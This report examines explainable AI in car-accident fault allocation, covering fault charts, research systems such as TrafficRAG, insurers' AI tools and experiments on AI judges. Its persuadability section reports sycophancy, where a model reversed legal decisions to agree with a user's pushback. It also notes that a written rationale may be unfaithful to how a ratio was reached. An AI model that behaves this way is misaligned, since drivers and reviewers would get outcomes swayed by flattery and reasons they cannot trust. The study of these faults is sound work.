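# Explainable AI and Trust in Automated Legal Judgements, from Car-Accident Fault to the Courtroom

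## How fault is divided after a crash, and what explanation and trust mean

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people how an AI system works or why it reached a particular result. It matters to law because some insurers now use AI to propose how two drivers should share the blame for a collision, and courts are trying it for research, recommendations and drafting. Explanations may lead the people affected by a system to trust it more, but whether it deserves that trust depends on how good its decisions are. Car accidents are a useful case to study because fault allocation, the division of responsibility between the parties, usually produces a percentage that determines a payment. In several countries, the tables used to set that percentage are public.

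### Negligence and shared fault

A driver is negligent if they cause harm by failing to take the care the law expects of a reasonable driver. Traffic law spells out much of that care. In Ontario, for example, a driver turning left must yield to oncoming traffic and, as the legal news service Mondaq explains, must keep a proper lookout even when other drivers are breaking the law.

Often both drivers were careless. Under the old English common-law rule of contributory negligence, a claimant who was even slightly at fault received no compensation. Most legal systems now use some form of comparative fault, which reduces a claimant's compensation in proportion to their share of the blame. In Britain, under the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, a court reduces damages to the extent it thinks "just and equitable" considering the claimant's share in the responsibility, but the Act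 gives no formula for calculating the reduction.

Judges have had to fill the gap by weighing how strongly each party's act contributed to the damage and how blameworthy each party was. *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) concerned a child who stepped out from behind a school minibus on a winter's evening. In its summary of the ruling, the UK Supreme Court accepted that there is "no demonstrably correct apportionment" and that different judges may legitimately differ. Its five judges themselves disagreed, allowing the appeal by three to two. There is therefore no true split against which to measure an AI system's 70:30, though that figure can still be wrong if it rests on false facts or falls outside the range a sensible judge would accept.

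### Fault-ratio charts

Published fault-ratio charts limit this freedom. They list common types of accident, with a base ratio for each and adjustments for circumstances such as speeding.

Tanase (1990), in *The Management of Disputes*, describes how Japan got its chart. In 1962, as accidents multiplied, the Tokyo District Court set up a Traffic Section. Its judges sorted collisions into a manageable number of patterns, using only facts apparent from the police report, and gave each pattern a fixed percentage, "in a sense arbitrarily". Every court in Japan came to use the scheme. In the version Tanase reproduced, when two cars collide at a crossing of equal roads without signals, the split starts at 40:60 if both or neither slowed down, 20:80 if only the first car did, and 60:40 if only the second did. Further percentage points depend on factors such as whether one vehicle was a truck.

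The chart was meant partly to build trust. Okamoto, Kanda and Ishida (2006), in *Differences between the Standard of Comparative Negligence and College Students*, recount that when similar crashes drew different ratios in different regions or before different judges, the parties felt unfairly treated and came to distrust the settlement process. Judges wanted a method and results they could explain objectively. However, the chart does not always match lay opinion. Okamoto and colleagues asked 112 students to divide fault in eleven accidents, and the students generally assigned less fault to the main party at fault than the chart did. Their average answer differed from the chart by at least ten points in five cases, and in six after judges revised the chart in 2004. Disagreement was greatest where each side had some claim to the right of way, such as when a pedestrian crossed on red in front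 of a car with a green light. Students are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that a driver may distrust a ratio that is correct by the official standard.

Other places have fault charts with different authority. The General Insurance Association of Korea publishes one and sends it to insurers and major courts. In June 2023, following court rulings, it raised the base share of fault for a driver making an unprotected left turn from 80% to 90%, which can be adjusted up to 100%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fault Ratio for Unprotected Left Turns Increased... Automobile Accident Fault Standards Revised*. Adjustments can add 10 to 30 points to the share of a leading driver who stops suddenly for no reason, according to the same newspaper's *The General Insurance Association Reveals Common Types of Car Accidents*.

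Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990), a regulation that binds insurers, are blunter. Insurers must disregard weather, road conditions and visibility, and most entries put all the fault on one driver. Where no entry fits, the ordinary rules of law apply. Dutton Brock's *In the Matter of the Insurance Act* (2019), an arbitration decision between insurers, calls the resulting division of fault "fairly arbitrary". The rules let insurers decide fault more quickly and predictably, but with less attention to the individual case.

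Few of these disputes reach a judge. *Legal Process for Traffic Accidents in Japan* (Miyake & Partners, 2025) explains that a driver in Japan reports the crash to the police, then deals mainly with the other side's insurer, and sues only if negotiation fails. Tanase found that fewer than 1% of Japanese injury accidents reached court in 1986, while claimants in the United States litigated about a fifth of their claims. Mediators handle many of the rest. Japan's traffic dispute centre, JCSTAD, reports in its *Business Summary 2024* (2025) that about 88% of completed cases over ten years ended in a settlement. The Asia Business Daily reports that a driver in Korea who disputes the division of fault can go to a Fault Ratio Dispute Review Committee.

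The police influence how fault is divided more than their formal role suggests. In Tanase's account, Japanese officers work out an agreed version of events with the drivers at the scene and have them sign it, and hardly anyone challenges those facts later. Once the facts are fixed, choosing the chart entry is nearly clerical, and software can already help. Korea's public portal now suggests a chart when a user describes the crash in everyday language, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Search as You Speak"... Revamp of Automobile Accident Fault Ratio Information Portal*.

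### An invented left-turn crash

In an invented case, driver A turns left across the path of driver B, who is coming the other way and speeding. The chart assigns 80% of the fault to A and 20% to B. B's speeding shifts ten points from A to B, so the final split is 70:30. B has lost 10,000 and recovers 7,000 from A's insurer.

Under Ontario's rules, A would bear 100% of the fault unless police charged B with exceeding the speed limit by 16 kilometres per hour or more, in which case insurers would apply ordinary law instead. In the United States, the outcome depends on the state. The table applies the 70:30 split to the main rules, using the counts in the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026).

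| Rule | Where | B (30% at fault) recovers | A (70% at fault) recovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributory negligence: any fault bars the claim | 4 states and Washington, D.C. | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pure comparative fault: no bar | 10 states | 7,000 | 30% of A's own loss |
| Bar at 50% fault | 10 states | 7,000 | Nothing |
| Bar at 51% fault | 25 states | 7,000 | Nothing |

South Dakota, the remaining state, compares fault only if the claimant's negligence was slight. New York is one of the ten pure states, but since May 2026 it has barred claimants in most motor-injury suits if they bear more than half the fault.

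Wisconsin bars claimants from recovering anything if they are more than 50% at fault, so a claimant with a $10,000 loss recovers $5,000 at 50% fault and nothing at 51%. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) analysed findings from nearly a thousand negligence suits and found that juries in states with such a bar were substantially less likely to put a claimant above 50% than juries in states without one. Some of that gap could arise because claimants with weak cases stay out of court in states with a bar. Best and Donohue read it as manipulation, with jurors choosing the payment first and fitting the percentage to it. If they are right, past verdicts are an imperfect standard for evaluating an AI system, since some of the percentages reflect what jurors wanted to award.

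### What an explanation can contain

Suppose an AI system proposed the 70:30 split. An explanation is any information about how the system works or why it reached this result. Some legal systems give people a right to an explanation.

A process explanation describes how the system works in general. B might read that the software takes the facts from the police report, finds the matching chart entry and applies the listed adjustments, and that a claims handler reviews each result. This may reassure B about the method, but it cannot reveal a mistake in B's own case, because every driver would get the same text.

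An outcome explanation gives reasons for this result. It can take at least five forms, shown here with invented wording:

- Feature weights: "Starting from an even split, the left turn across oncoming traffic added 30 points to A's share. B's speed took 10 points off it."
- A counterfactual: "If B had kept to the speed limit, A's share would have been 80% and B would have recovered 8,000."
- The rule applied: "The chart sets 80:20 for a left turn across an oncoming car and moves ten points to an oncoming driver who was speeding."
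- Similar past cases: "In three earlier crashes of this kind, courts put the turning driver's share at 65%, 70% and 75%."
- A written rationale: "A had a duty to give way and turned without a safe gap. B's speed left A less time to judge the gap, so B bears part of the loss."

B can check some of these forms more easily than others. B can compare the rule with the public chart. Past cases can mislead if they are poorly selected, and B cannot see the ones the system left out. Feature weights could reveal that a legally irrelevant factor, such as the age of B's car, influenced the result. A written rationale is the easiest to read and most resembles a judgment, but the system may have written it after reaching the number in some other way. An explanation is faithful only if it correctly describes what produced the output, so the rationale above could be legally sound and still be unfaithful.

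All five take B's speed as given. Citing earlier research, Rehman (2026) notes in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* that an explanation's benefit depends largely on whether it lets people verify the output. B therefore needs to know whether the speed figure came from a camera or from A's recollection, because B's speed is the fact most worth contesting.

### Trust, reliance and fairness

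Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a decision-maker, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the system's split of fault. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) treats trust as a subjective belief and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that people sometimes rely on the party they trust less. For example, a claims handler with two hundred open files may approve the software's figure despite doubting it.

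Deference goes further than reliance because the person replaces their own judgement with the system's. A handler who accepts the system's 70:30 split without opening the dashcam footage has deferred to it. If the handler watches the footage, concludes that 70:30 is about right and then signs, they have relied on the system without deferring to it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly how well it does the task. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. For example, if software is nearly always right about rear-end collisions but often wrong about left turns where speed is disputed, a claims handler with calibrated trust would quickly accept its findings on the first and investigate the second. Overtrust, which is more trust or reliance than the system's reliability warrants, leads people to accept bad advice, while distrust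 of a reliable system leads them to reject good advice.

Asking people about their trust in a system cannot establish whether that trust matches the system's performance. Rehman surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who believed their trust was well matched also reported relying on the system more. Rehman stresses that this is perceived calibration, because the survey did not measure how well any system performed. Mehrotra and colleagues did measure performance, though in a task far from law, in which 160 participants estimated the calories in a meal with help from an AI agent. Participants' trust was appropriate to the agent's performance more often when the agent was explicit about possible biases in its data or algorithms, but their reported trust grew and recovered best when it was candid about its abilities and confidence.

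Perceived procedural justice, another separate measure, is how fair people find the way a decision was made, apart from whether they won. B may be angry about losing 3,000 but still think the procedure was fair, perhaps because someone listened to B's account of the crash. B may also be satisfied with the money but think the procedure was very unfair.

The effect of trust depends on a person's role. A and B are decision subjects, the people whose case the system decides, and their trust affects whether they settle or contest the decision. A human reviewer is the claims handler, arbitrator or judge who receives the output and is responsible for the decision, and their trust affects how closely they check the output. An onlooker, such as a citizen who reads about the case or a volunteer in an experiment, has no stake in it, and their trust mainly affects public support for the institution.

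Findings about people in one role may not apply to people in another. *Difference of Responsibility Judgments among Actor, Observer, and Standard of Comparative Negligence* (Okamoto, Shimazaki and Ishida, 2011) cites one earlier study in which people judged a driver more harshly as observers than when they imagined being the driver, and another that found no difference. To examine this with accidents on the chart, Okamoto and colleagues showed separate groups of students images of crashes from the injurer's, the victim's or an observer's viewpoint.

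B is suspicious of the 70:30 split until an explanation persuades him to accept it. If he really was speeding, the extra trust has helped him avoid a pointless dispute. But if the speed figure belonged to another car, the chart result should have been 80:20 and B should have received 8,000, so the same explanation and the same rise in trust have cost him 1,000. If the claims handler trusts the figure too, the last person who could catch the mistake is no longer looking for it. A questionnaire on the day of the settlement would show the same level of trust in both cases, and only a check of the speed record would show whether the figure was B's.

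## AI systems that divide fault after a car crash

Newer systems for dividing fault turn dashcam footage into a written account of the crash, then look up traffic rules and past cases that fit it. They propose a split and write a report giving reasons. Two papers from 2026 describe and test such systems under Chinese traffic law. Insurers in Japan and Korea already use AI to propose fault ratios, but they disclose much less than the papers do about how well their systems work.

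### Sorting crashes into types

An older approach used AI only to recognise the type of crash and took the fault ratio from a chart. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Split liability assessment in car accident using 3D convolutional neural network*, trained a neural network on dashcam clips labelled with entries from the Korean insurers' chart. The chart lists 109 types of car-to-car accident, but they tested only three: an oncoming car crosses the centre line and hits the filming driver (who bears 0% of the fault), a car changes lanes into the filming driver (30%), and the filming driver runs into the car ahead (100%). The network classified short pieces of the final three seconds before impact, and the type assigned to the majority of pieces was the result.

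The best version classified 19 of 21 test clips correctly (90.5%). It misclassified two wrong-way crashes, in which the filming driver was blameless. The network's average error across the 21 clips was about 3 percentage points of fault if it mistook these crashes for lane changes, or 9.5 points if it mistook them for rear-end collisions. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much money the mistakes would cost.

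The 1,267 clips that Lee and Lee gathered from video sites were also unbalanced. The filming driver bore no fault in more than 60% of them, since people rarely post their own mistakes. A program that always cleared the filming driver would have looked fairly accurate on this collection.

According to Lee and Lee, a driver's own footage is sufficient to judge 64 of the 109 accident types and sometimes sufficient for another 32. The remaining 13 need other evidence, such as the other driver's video.

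### How TrafficRAG produces a ratio and a report

*Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrafficRAG, a prototype that writes a full liability report. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes using documents found by a search. One author works at Sichuan Police College, and the paper presents the system as an aid to traffic administrators and legal experts, who must review a report before it can have legal effect.

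In the invented left-turn crash, A turns across the path of B, who is speeding. TrafficRAG would sample three frames per second from the dashcam video, clean them up and keep a limited number. A car at 60 km/h moves more than five metres between sampled frames. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, would then describe the crash under four headings: the scene, the participants, the sequence of their actions and any cues that bear on liability. Here the cues might be that A turned without yielding and that B was above the speed limit.

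TrafficRAG uses this description to search 265 provisions of Chinese traffic law and 671 past accident cases in two ways. BM25, a standard search formula, scores each text by the words it shares with the description, giving rare words more weight. Dense retrieval converts texts into lists of numbers and compares how close those numbers are, so it can match "failed to give way" with "did not yield". The system rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, then adds 60% of the dense score to 40% of the BM25 score. To use invented numbers, a provision on left turns with a dense score of 0.9 and a BM25 score of 0.5 would get 0.74. A provision on speeding with scores of 0.6 and 1.0 would get 0.76 and rank just above it.

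TrafficRAG then scores provisions and cases again in pairs. A pair scores well if the case resembles the crash, the provision applies to the crash, and the two are consistent on liability, which the system checks with fixed rules. For example, a provision on yielding would pair well with a case in which the turning driver bore most of the blame. Finally, the language model Qwen3-Max uses the crash description and the best pairs to fill in a template with sections for the course of the accident, the evidence and legal basis, the division of fault, and the conclusion.

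Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. Without any retrieval, the proposed shares were off by an average of 31.81 percentage points. Adding only the legal provisions reduced the error to 23.58 points, adding only the past cases reduced it to 15.69, and adding both reduced it to 10.36. Scoring them in pairs reduced it further, to 5.48. Past cases probably help more with the ratio because a statute can establish that one party should have yielded, but seldom how many points of fault to assign for that failure. However, using past cases means the system may repeat any bias in them, a risk the paper acknowledges.

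In one test crash, a car door opened into a non-motor vehicle coming from behind. Without retrieval, the system produced a vague conclusion with little legal support. With only past cases, it handled the accident plausibly but cited weak authority. With only legal provisions, it applied the law more soundly but left out practical detail. The full version came closest to the reference report.

### What an average error of 5.48 points means

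Li and colleagues scored every system against reference reports that human annotators completed. The table compares TrafficRAG with the best competing system on each measure.

| Measure | What it counts | TrafficRAG | Best competitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key evidence recall | Share of the relevant evidence that the system found | 82.87% | 77.31% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Statute recall | Share of the correct provisions that the report cited | 84.79% | 81.83% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
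| Legal-norm accuracy | Reports with the right conclusion and at least one correct provision | 77.32% | 72.41% (DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| Factual faithfulness | Share of factual claims with support in the facts or retrieved texts | 81.71% | 76.99% (Gemini-3.1-Pro) |
| Error in the liability ratio | Average distance from the reference shares, in percentage points | 5.48 | 7.31 (Gemini-3.1-Pro) |

The error in the ratio is a mean absolute error. For each party, it takes the gap between the proposed share and the reference share, ignoring whether the gap is up or down. It averages the gaps within each case and then across all cases:

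Mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ (1/m) Σ |proposed share − reference share|

Here N is the number of cases and m is the number of parties in a case. Suppose the reference split for the left-turn crash is 70:30 and the system proposes 80:20. The error is (|80 − 70| + |20 − 30|) / 2, or 10 points, and B receives 8,000 instead of 7,000. An error of 5.48 points would change the amount B receives by 548.

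Li and colleagues report only the average error, and very different systems could have the same average. A system that missed by five or six points in every case would average about 5.5 points, and so would one that was exactly right in seventeen cases out of eighteen but put all the blame on the wrong driver in the eighteenth. Small errors can also matter a lot near a legal threshold. Under Wisconsin's 50% limit, for example, a system that raised a driver's share of the fault from 48% to 53% would leave the driver with no compensation.

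Nearly a quarter of the reports either reached the wrong conclusion or cited none of the correct provisions, and a report that passed this test could still have cited provisions that did not apply. Almost one factual claim in five lacked support. Even a perfect score for "factual faithfulness" would not make a report a faithful explanation, because the score does not measure whether the stated reasons produced the fault ratio.

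Results are likely to be worse on real disputes, for two reasons. The annotators corrected machine-written descriptions of the videos, so any misreading they missed became part of the answer key. They also revised or excluded cases in which the facts were unclear or the legal support was weak, which are the cases people argue about. Lee and Lee cite Korean figures in which one side bore all the fault in 80% of reported accidents and the other 20% were disputed. A system could get a low average error by handling the easy 80% well.

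### A panel of AI judges

In *Interpretable Traffic Responsibility from Dashcam Video via Legal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Yang and Zhang (2026) have their system assign each accident one of six responsibility types, which is easier than predicting a percentage of fault. Their dataset, C-TRAIL, contains about 1,000 dashcam videos with written accident descriptions, each labelled with a responsibility type. Each type comes with a fixed list of provisions from Chinese traffic law. A language model suggested the labels, and annotators with driving experience and basic legal knowledge corrected them. The test scores only the type, so it doesn't measure whether a system can correctly divide fault 70:30 rather than 80:20.

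The method begins with a video module that estimates the filming car's speed and steering, divides the recording into events and captions each one. A software agent merges these captions with the human-written description into one statement of facts. Another agent retrieves 100 legal documents by matching words and keeps the ten closest in meaning. One AI "judge" then drafts a judgment from the facts, a second checks it against statutes and precedents, and a third weighs the draft and the criticism and writes the final version. All three are the same legal language model with different instructions, so they may share blind spots that three people would not.

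The system chose the right responsibility type in 86.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for GPT-4 and 85.1% for an earlier system that simulates court debate. Yang and Zhang also report that their system found a core statute in 73.2% of cases. That figure is puzzling because, by their definition, choosing the right type automatically includes its statutes, so the statute score should be at least 86.4%. Perhaps they applied a stricter test than the one they describe.

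The comparison with video question-answering models is more informative. The strongest of these, SeViLA, picked the correct cause of an accident about 89% of the time on the larger collection from which C-TRAIL comes. On C-TRAIL, it chose the right responsibility type in only 39.7% of cases, so identifying the cause of a crash is evidently a different skill from deciding who is responsible for it.

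Most of the accuracy on C-TRAIL came from the text. A model given only the human-written description was right in 81.4% of cases, and adding the video captions raised this to 82.3%. Those descriptions concentrate on causes and liability, so a person had already done much of the analysis. An insurer seldom has such a neutral account at the start of a claim and instead has to work from the versions of two drivers who each have money at stake.

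### How a misread video becomes a convincing report

Suppose the vision-language model wrongly describes B as speeding. TrafficRAG's search will return provisions and cases about speeding, and the pairing step will favour those that agree with one another. The language model that generates the report receives the description and the selected texts, but not the video, and is instructed to keep the report consistent with both. The report therefore states that B exceeded the limit, cites a real provision and case, and shifts ten points of fault to B. Every check after the first step compares one text with another, so none is likely to catch the mistake.

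An omission would affect the report in the same way. If B was speeding but the description leaves that out, the search would not target speeding cases, and the report may contain a competent argument for 80:20. Small factual differences can change the split greatly, as the Japanese lawyer Tomochika (2024) stressed in *Using Video Data as Evidence*, a set of slides on dashcam footage in accident claims.

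Li and colleagues list the spread of video errors among their system's limitations, but they did not measure how often such an error changed the ratio. Yang and Zhang tried to contain the problem by having their system follow the human-written description when a caption conflicts with it on a core fact. Even so, when they removed the part of the video module that tracks the car's motion, accuracy fell to 76.3%, below the 81.4% from the human text alone. Most likely, poor captions still got into the statement of facts and lowered accuracy.

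*Apparatus and Method for Calculating Ratio of Negligence Based on 3D Simulator* (2023), a patent notice from Pusan National University, ERC/CEPT, proposes reconstructing a car's route from its camera footage, then replaying the crash in simulation with different braking or steering by each driver. This could produce a useful counterfactual, such as "had B braked a second earlier, the cars would have missed each other". But the simulation relies on the same footage, so if the software has misjudged B's speed, the counterfactual will also be wrong.

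A human reviewer who reads only the finished report is unlikely to notice factual errors, because the cited law is real and the argument follows from the stated facts. The reviewer has to check those facts against the evidence, which would take minutes if the report linked a claim such as "B was speeding" to particular video frames or to a GPS reading from B's own car.

### What insurers have put into use

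Sompo Japan planned to introduce software in 2019 that would use AI to calculate each party's share of fault in a crash, according to Asia Insurance Review's *Japan* (2019). It would cover about 100,000 vehicles with dashcams. The software, which Sompo was developing with the image-analysis company Genext, would reconstruct the collision from video and GPS data and compare it with past accidents. Sompo expected to settle claims in one or two weeks instead of nearly two months. The report doesn't mention any explanation for drivers or any employee who would approve the percentages. Sompo's parent company announced AI technology for judging car accidents in January 2021, and Professor Yamanishi of the University of Tokyo was a technical adviser, according to the university's *Development of AI technology for automobile accident judgement* (2021).

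Two other Japanese insurers have been clearer about what customers see. In 2020, Tokio Marine & Nichido announced a system that analyses video and sensor data, recreates the accident and determines the fault ratio automatically. The insurer can give customers the analysis, but it pays only after discussing the claim with them. Aioi Nissay Dowa (2020) introduced software that works out what happened and supports the decision on fault. It also estimates the other car's speed, which is the fact B would most want to contest.

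Since March 2023, Aioi Nissay Dowa has also sent customers an automatically generated video about their fault ratio, which it describes in *Explanatory Videos on Fault Ratios from Connected-Device Data* (2023). An employee first phones the customer and, if they agree, sends a link. The video lasts about five minutes, explains the reasoning behind the ratio and shows a 3D reconstruction of the crash. It is the fullest outcome explanation that any of these insurers has announced. A driver can compare the animation with their memory and object, for example, that the other car was further away, which is hard to do with only a percentage. But the animation is made from the device data, so an error in the data would produce a clear, lifelike animation that is wrong.

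At KB Insurance in Korea, a generative AI agent recommends fault ratios to employees, who used to search the standard guidelines by hand. Since September 2025 the agent has read the reported details of an accident and recommended a ratio for that type of accident, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KB Insurance Introduces Generative AI-Based "Automobile Accident Fault Ratio" Assessment Service*. KB promises customers faster and "more objective" compensation. The article does not mention any reasons given with the recommendation, though employees can still look up the guidelines. It also does not say whether KB tells customers that AI proposed their ratio.

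DB Insurance gives fault determinations directly to customers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DB Insurance Launches "AI Fault Determination System Using Black Box Footage"*. A customer reporting an accident receives a link, uploads the dashcam footage with a description of what happened, and gets back the determination and "related information". The system covers only collisions between vehicles. It is unclear from the announcement whether a claims handler confirms the result, what happens if the description contradicts the footage, or how the system treats accidents that one driver's camera cannot settle. A DB representative expects the tool to increase customer trust because customers can take part in the process. Taking part may well increase their trust, but it would do so just as easily if the tool were inaccurate.

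The performance figures in these announcements are mostly about time. Sompo forecast weeks saved per claim, and Aioi Nissay Dowa calculated that its videos halve the length of an explanation and save staff about 1,500 hours a year. Neither KB's nor DB's announcement includes an accuracy rate, an average error or a count of disputed results. Insurers could produce such figures simply by counting how often employees change the proposed ratio and how often a mediator or court later changes it again.

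A driver who rejects an AI-proposed ratio mostly has to use the channels that existed before these systems. Sompo Japan customers who cannot resolve a complaint with the company can take it to the General Insurance Association of Japan, the designated body listed in Sompo's policy brochure, *THE Kuruma no Hoken*. Korean customers can take a dispute to the insurers' association, and Lee and Lee note that member companies must follow its settlements.

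These channels can correct a ratio, but they were not designed to find out why software got it wrong. Kim (2026), in *Will Insurance Payouts Be Reduced?*, reports that as Korean insurers use AI for more decisions, including fault, it remains unclear who is accountable for an incorrect judgement and how a customer can appeal. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Takes Over Medical Reviews and Fault Ratio Assessments* reports that Heo Chang-eon, president of Korea's Insurance Development Institute, urged insurers at an industry forum in September 2025 to address accountability and the reliability of their algorithms first. KB began using its fault-ratio agent six days after the forum.

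## Tests of AI legal judgement and of the reasons it gives

Whether a driver should trust an AI system's split of fault depends on how well the system decides, which is hard to measure. TrafficRAG's average error of 5.48 points shows how closely it agreed with human annotators, but courts accept that sensible judges can divide fault differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a legal question with a prescribed answer and counting how often a system reaches it. They can also choose a question on which good judges disagree, change something that should not matter, such as whose argument comes first, and see whether the result changes. Any reasons the system gives should also be faithful to how it decided. Otherwise, a driver who finds them convincing has learned little about the decision.

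### Choosing which state's law applies to a car accident

In *Silicon Formalism: Rules, Standards, and Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-5 a question with a prescribed answer. They repeated an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 US federal judges had 50 minutes each to decide an invented car-accident case. The judges had to choose which state's law governed the claim, not divide fault. That choice can affect the payment because states treat shared fault differently.

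The case had eight versions. The accident took place in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and either the claimant or the defendant was the more sympathetic party. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, that the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies, and the experimenters took this to be the state where both parties lived. For a crash in Kansas between two Nebraskans, the expected answer was therefore Kansas law in a Wyoming court and Nebraska law in a South Dakota court, regardless of which party was more sympathetic.

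GPT-5 gave the expected answer every time, while the judges gave it in 52% of cases. The table shows the results for all the models, as reported in Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
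| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, and so would always applying the law of the place of the accident, whichever court was hearing the case. In a summary of the experiment, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who should have used South Dakota's standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident instead.

The finer comparisons are weak because only seven or eight judges saw each version. Judges followed the law more often in Wyoming than in South Dakota, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the paper. In two of the Wyoming versions, every judge gave the expected answer. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favoured the sympathetic party.

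Posner and Saran caution that a low score does not mean the judges were careless. A standard gives a judge some discretion, so an apparent error may be a deliberate attempt to avoid a result that seems morally or socially wrong. This explanation is more plausible for South Dakota than for Wyoming, where the fixed rule leaves judges little discretion.

In an earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in a previous experiment. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had, whereas sympathy had some influence on the judges. Posner and Saran also tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide like the judges, but failed. The US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes a passage from the paper that describes the "apparent weakness" of human judges as "actually a strength",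 because they can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome.

How much this matters for fault allocation depends on the local law. Ontario's rules are blunt, and applying them mostly requires mechanical consistency. A British court has to find a share that is "just and equitable", and a system that only follows rules could fail to do that.

GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that it can apply a clear legal test to agreed facts. It is much weaker evidence that the model can judge a real crash, where the drivers dispute the facts and the answer is a percentage of fault. The training data may also have included the original experiment, since Klerman and Spamann published it in 2022.

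Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) are more sceptical about using such systems in court. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, they argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for narrower tasks such as interpreting a word in a contract. Posner himself doubts that AI will replace judges. In an April 2026 lecture, he said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" (described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

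### How far a better advocate can sway an AI judge

Disputes over fault usually leave more room for argument than the choice-of-law case did, and each driver's insurer or lawyer will try to use it. A judge should be open to persuasion, or there is no point in hearing the parties, but the result should not depend too much on who has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much it does when the judge is an AI.

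They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every appeal, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. They did not select cases about car accidents.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote five arguments from the facts alone and five more after reading a summary of the arguments in the real case. This produced 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each. An AI judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument from each side, and named the winner. The two arguments always came from different advocates. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge configurations, including large and small models and the same model with more or less reasoning.

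Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge unaffected by the quality of the advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half:

Persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are how many trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 75 of 100 trials, the score would be (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won.

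Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge (the paper's text gives the top figure as 71%, but its table works out to 70%). In the most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and over 90% of the time, most often when DeepSeek's chat model was the judge. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were harder to sway, but the stronger advocate still won 66% to 79% of the unequal contests they judged. A driver whose argument came from a weak model could be at a disadvantage against an insurer with a strong one.

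Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that AI models cannot be treated as objective analysts of law or facts. The experiment supports that, but it does not show that the models are easier to persuade than people, because Suttle and Lillis did not put the same arguments to human judges. Good barristers presumably win more than half of their close cases too.

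### When a steady judge is only guessing

A low persuadability score can mean that an AI judge decides independently, or that it can't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when set to minimal reasoning, but this is weak evidence of independence. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the model changed its decision in 58% of trials, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had decided at random.

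In the next test, each model first decided a case without any arguments and then received an argument only for the opposite result. GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning switched sides in 82% of trials. The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI switched in only 7% to 19%, which suggests that their steadiness came from their own assessments of the cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a large reasoning budget clearly preferred one party in 13 of the 15 cases, but that party had won the real appeal in only six of those 13. This does not prove the model wrong, since the human judges in those appeals had disagreed with one another.

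Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision much more often when the opposing argument came as a user's reply to that decision (55% to 66% of trials) than when the same argument came with the facts of the case (11% to 18%). Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. If an insurer's system behaved the same way, a driver who argued with it after seeing the ratio could get a better result than one who made the same points in the original claim.

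Swapping the order also affected the better models, though by less. Across all 20 configurations, the share of changed decisions ranged from 11% to 58%. Some of that is randomness, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. On its higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without any arguments, so two runs should disagree in at most about 6% of cases. When the order was swapped, 18% of its decisions changed, well beyond chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11%, but it was less consistent without arguments, so chance alone could explain that figure.

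The researcher Andy Wills, who has tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, cites evidence that the order of evidence can sway legal professionals too. Software is easier to check. An insurer could run each disputed claim twice, with the drivers' statements in opposite orders, and send any claim with two different results to a person.

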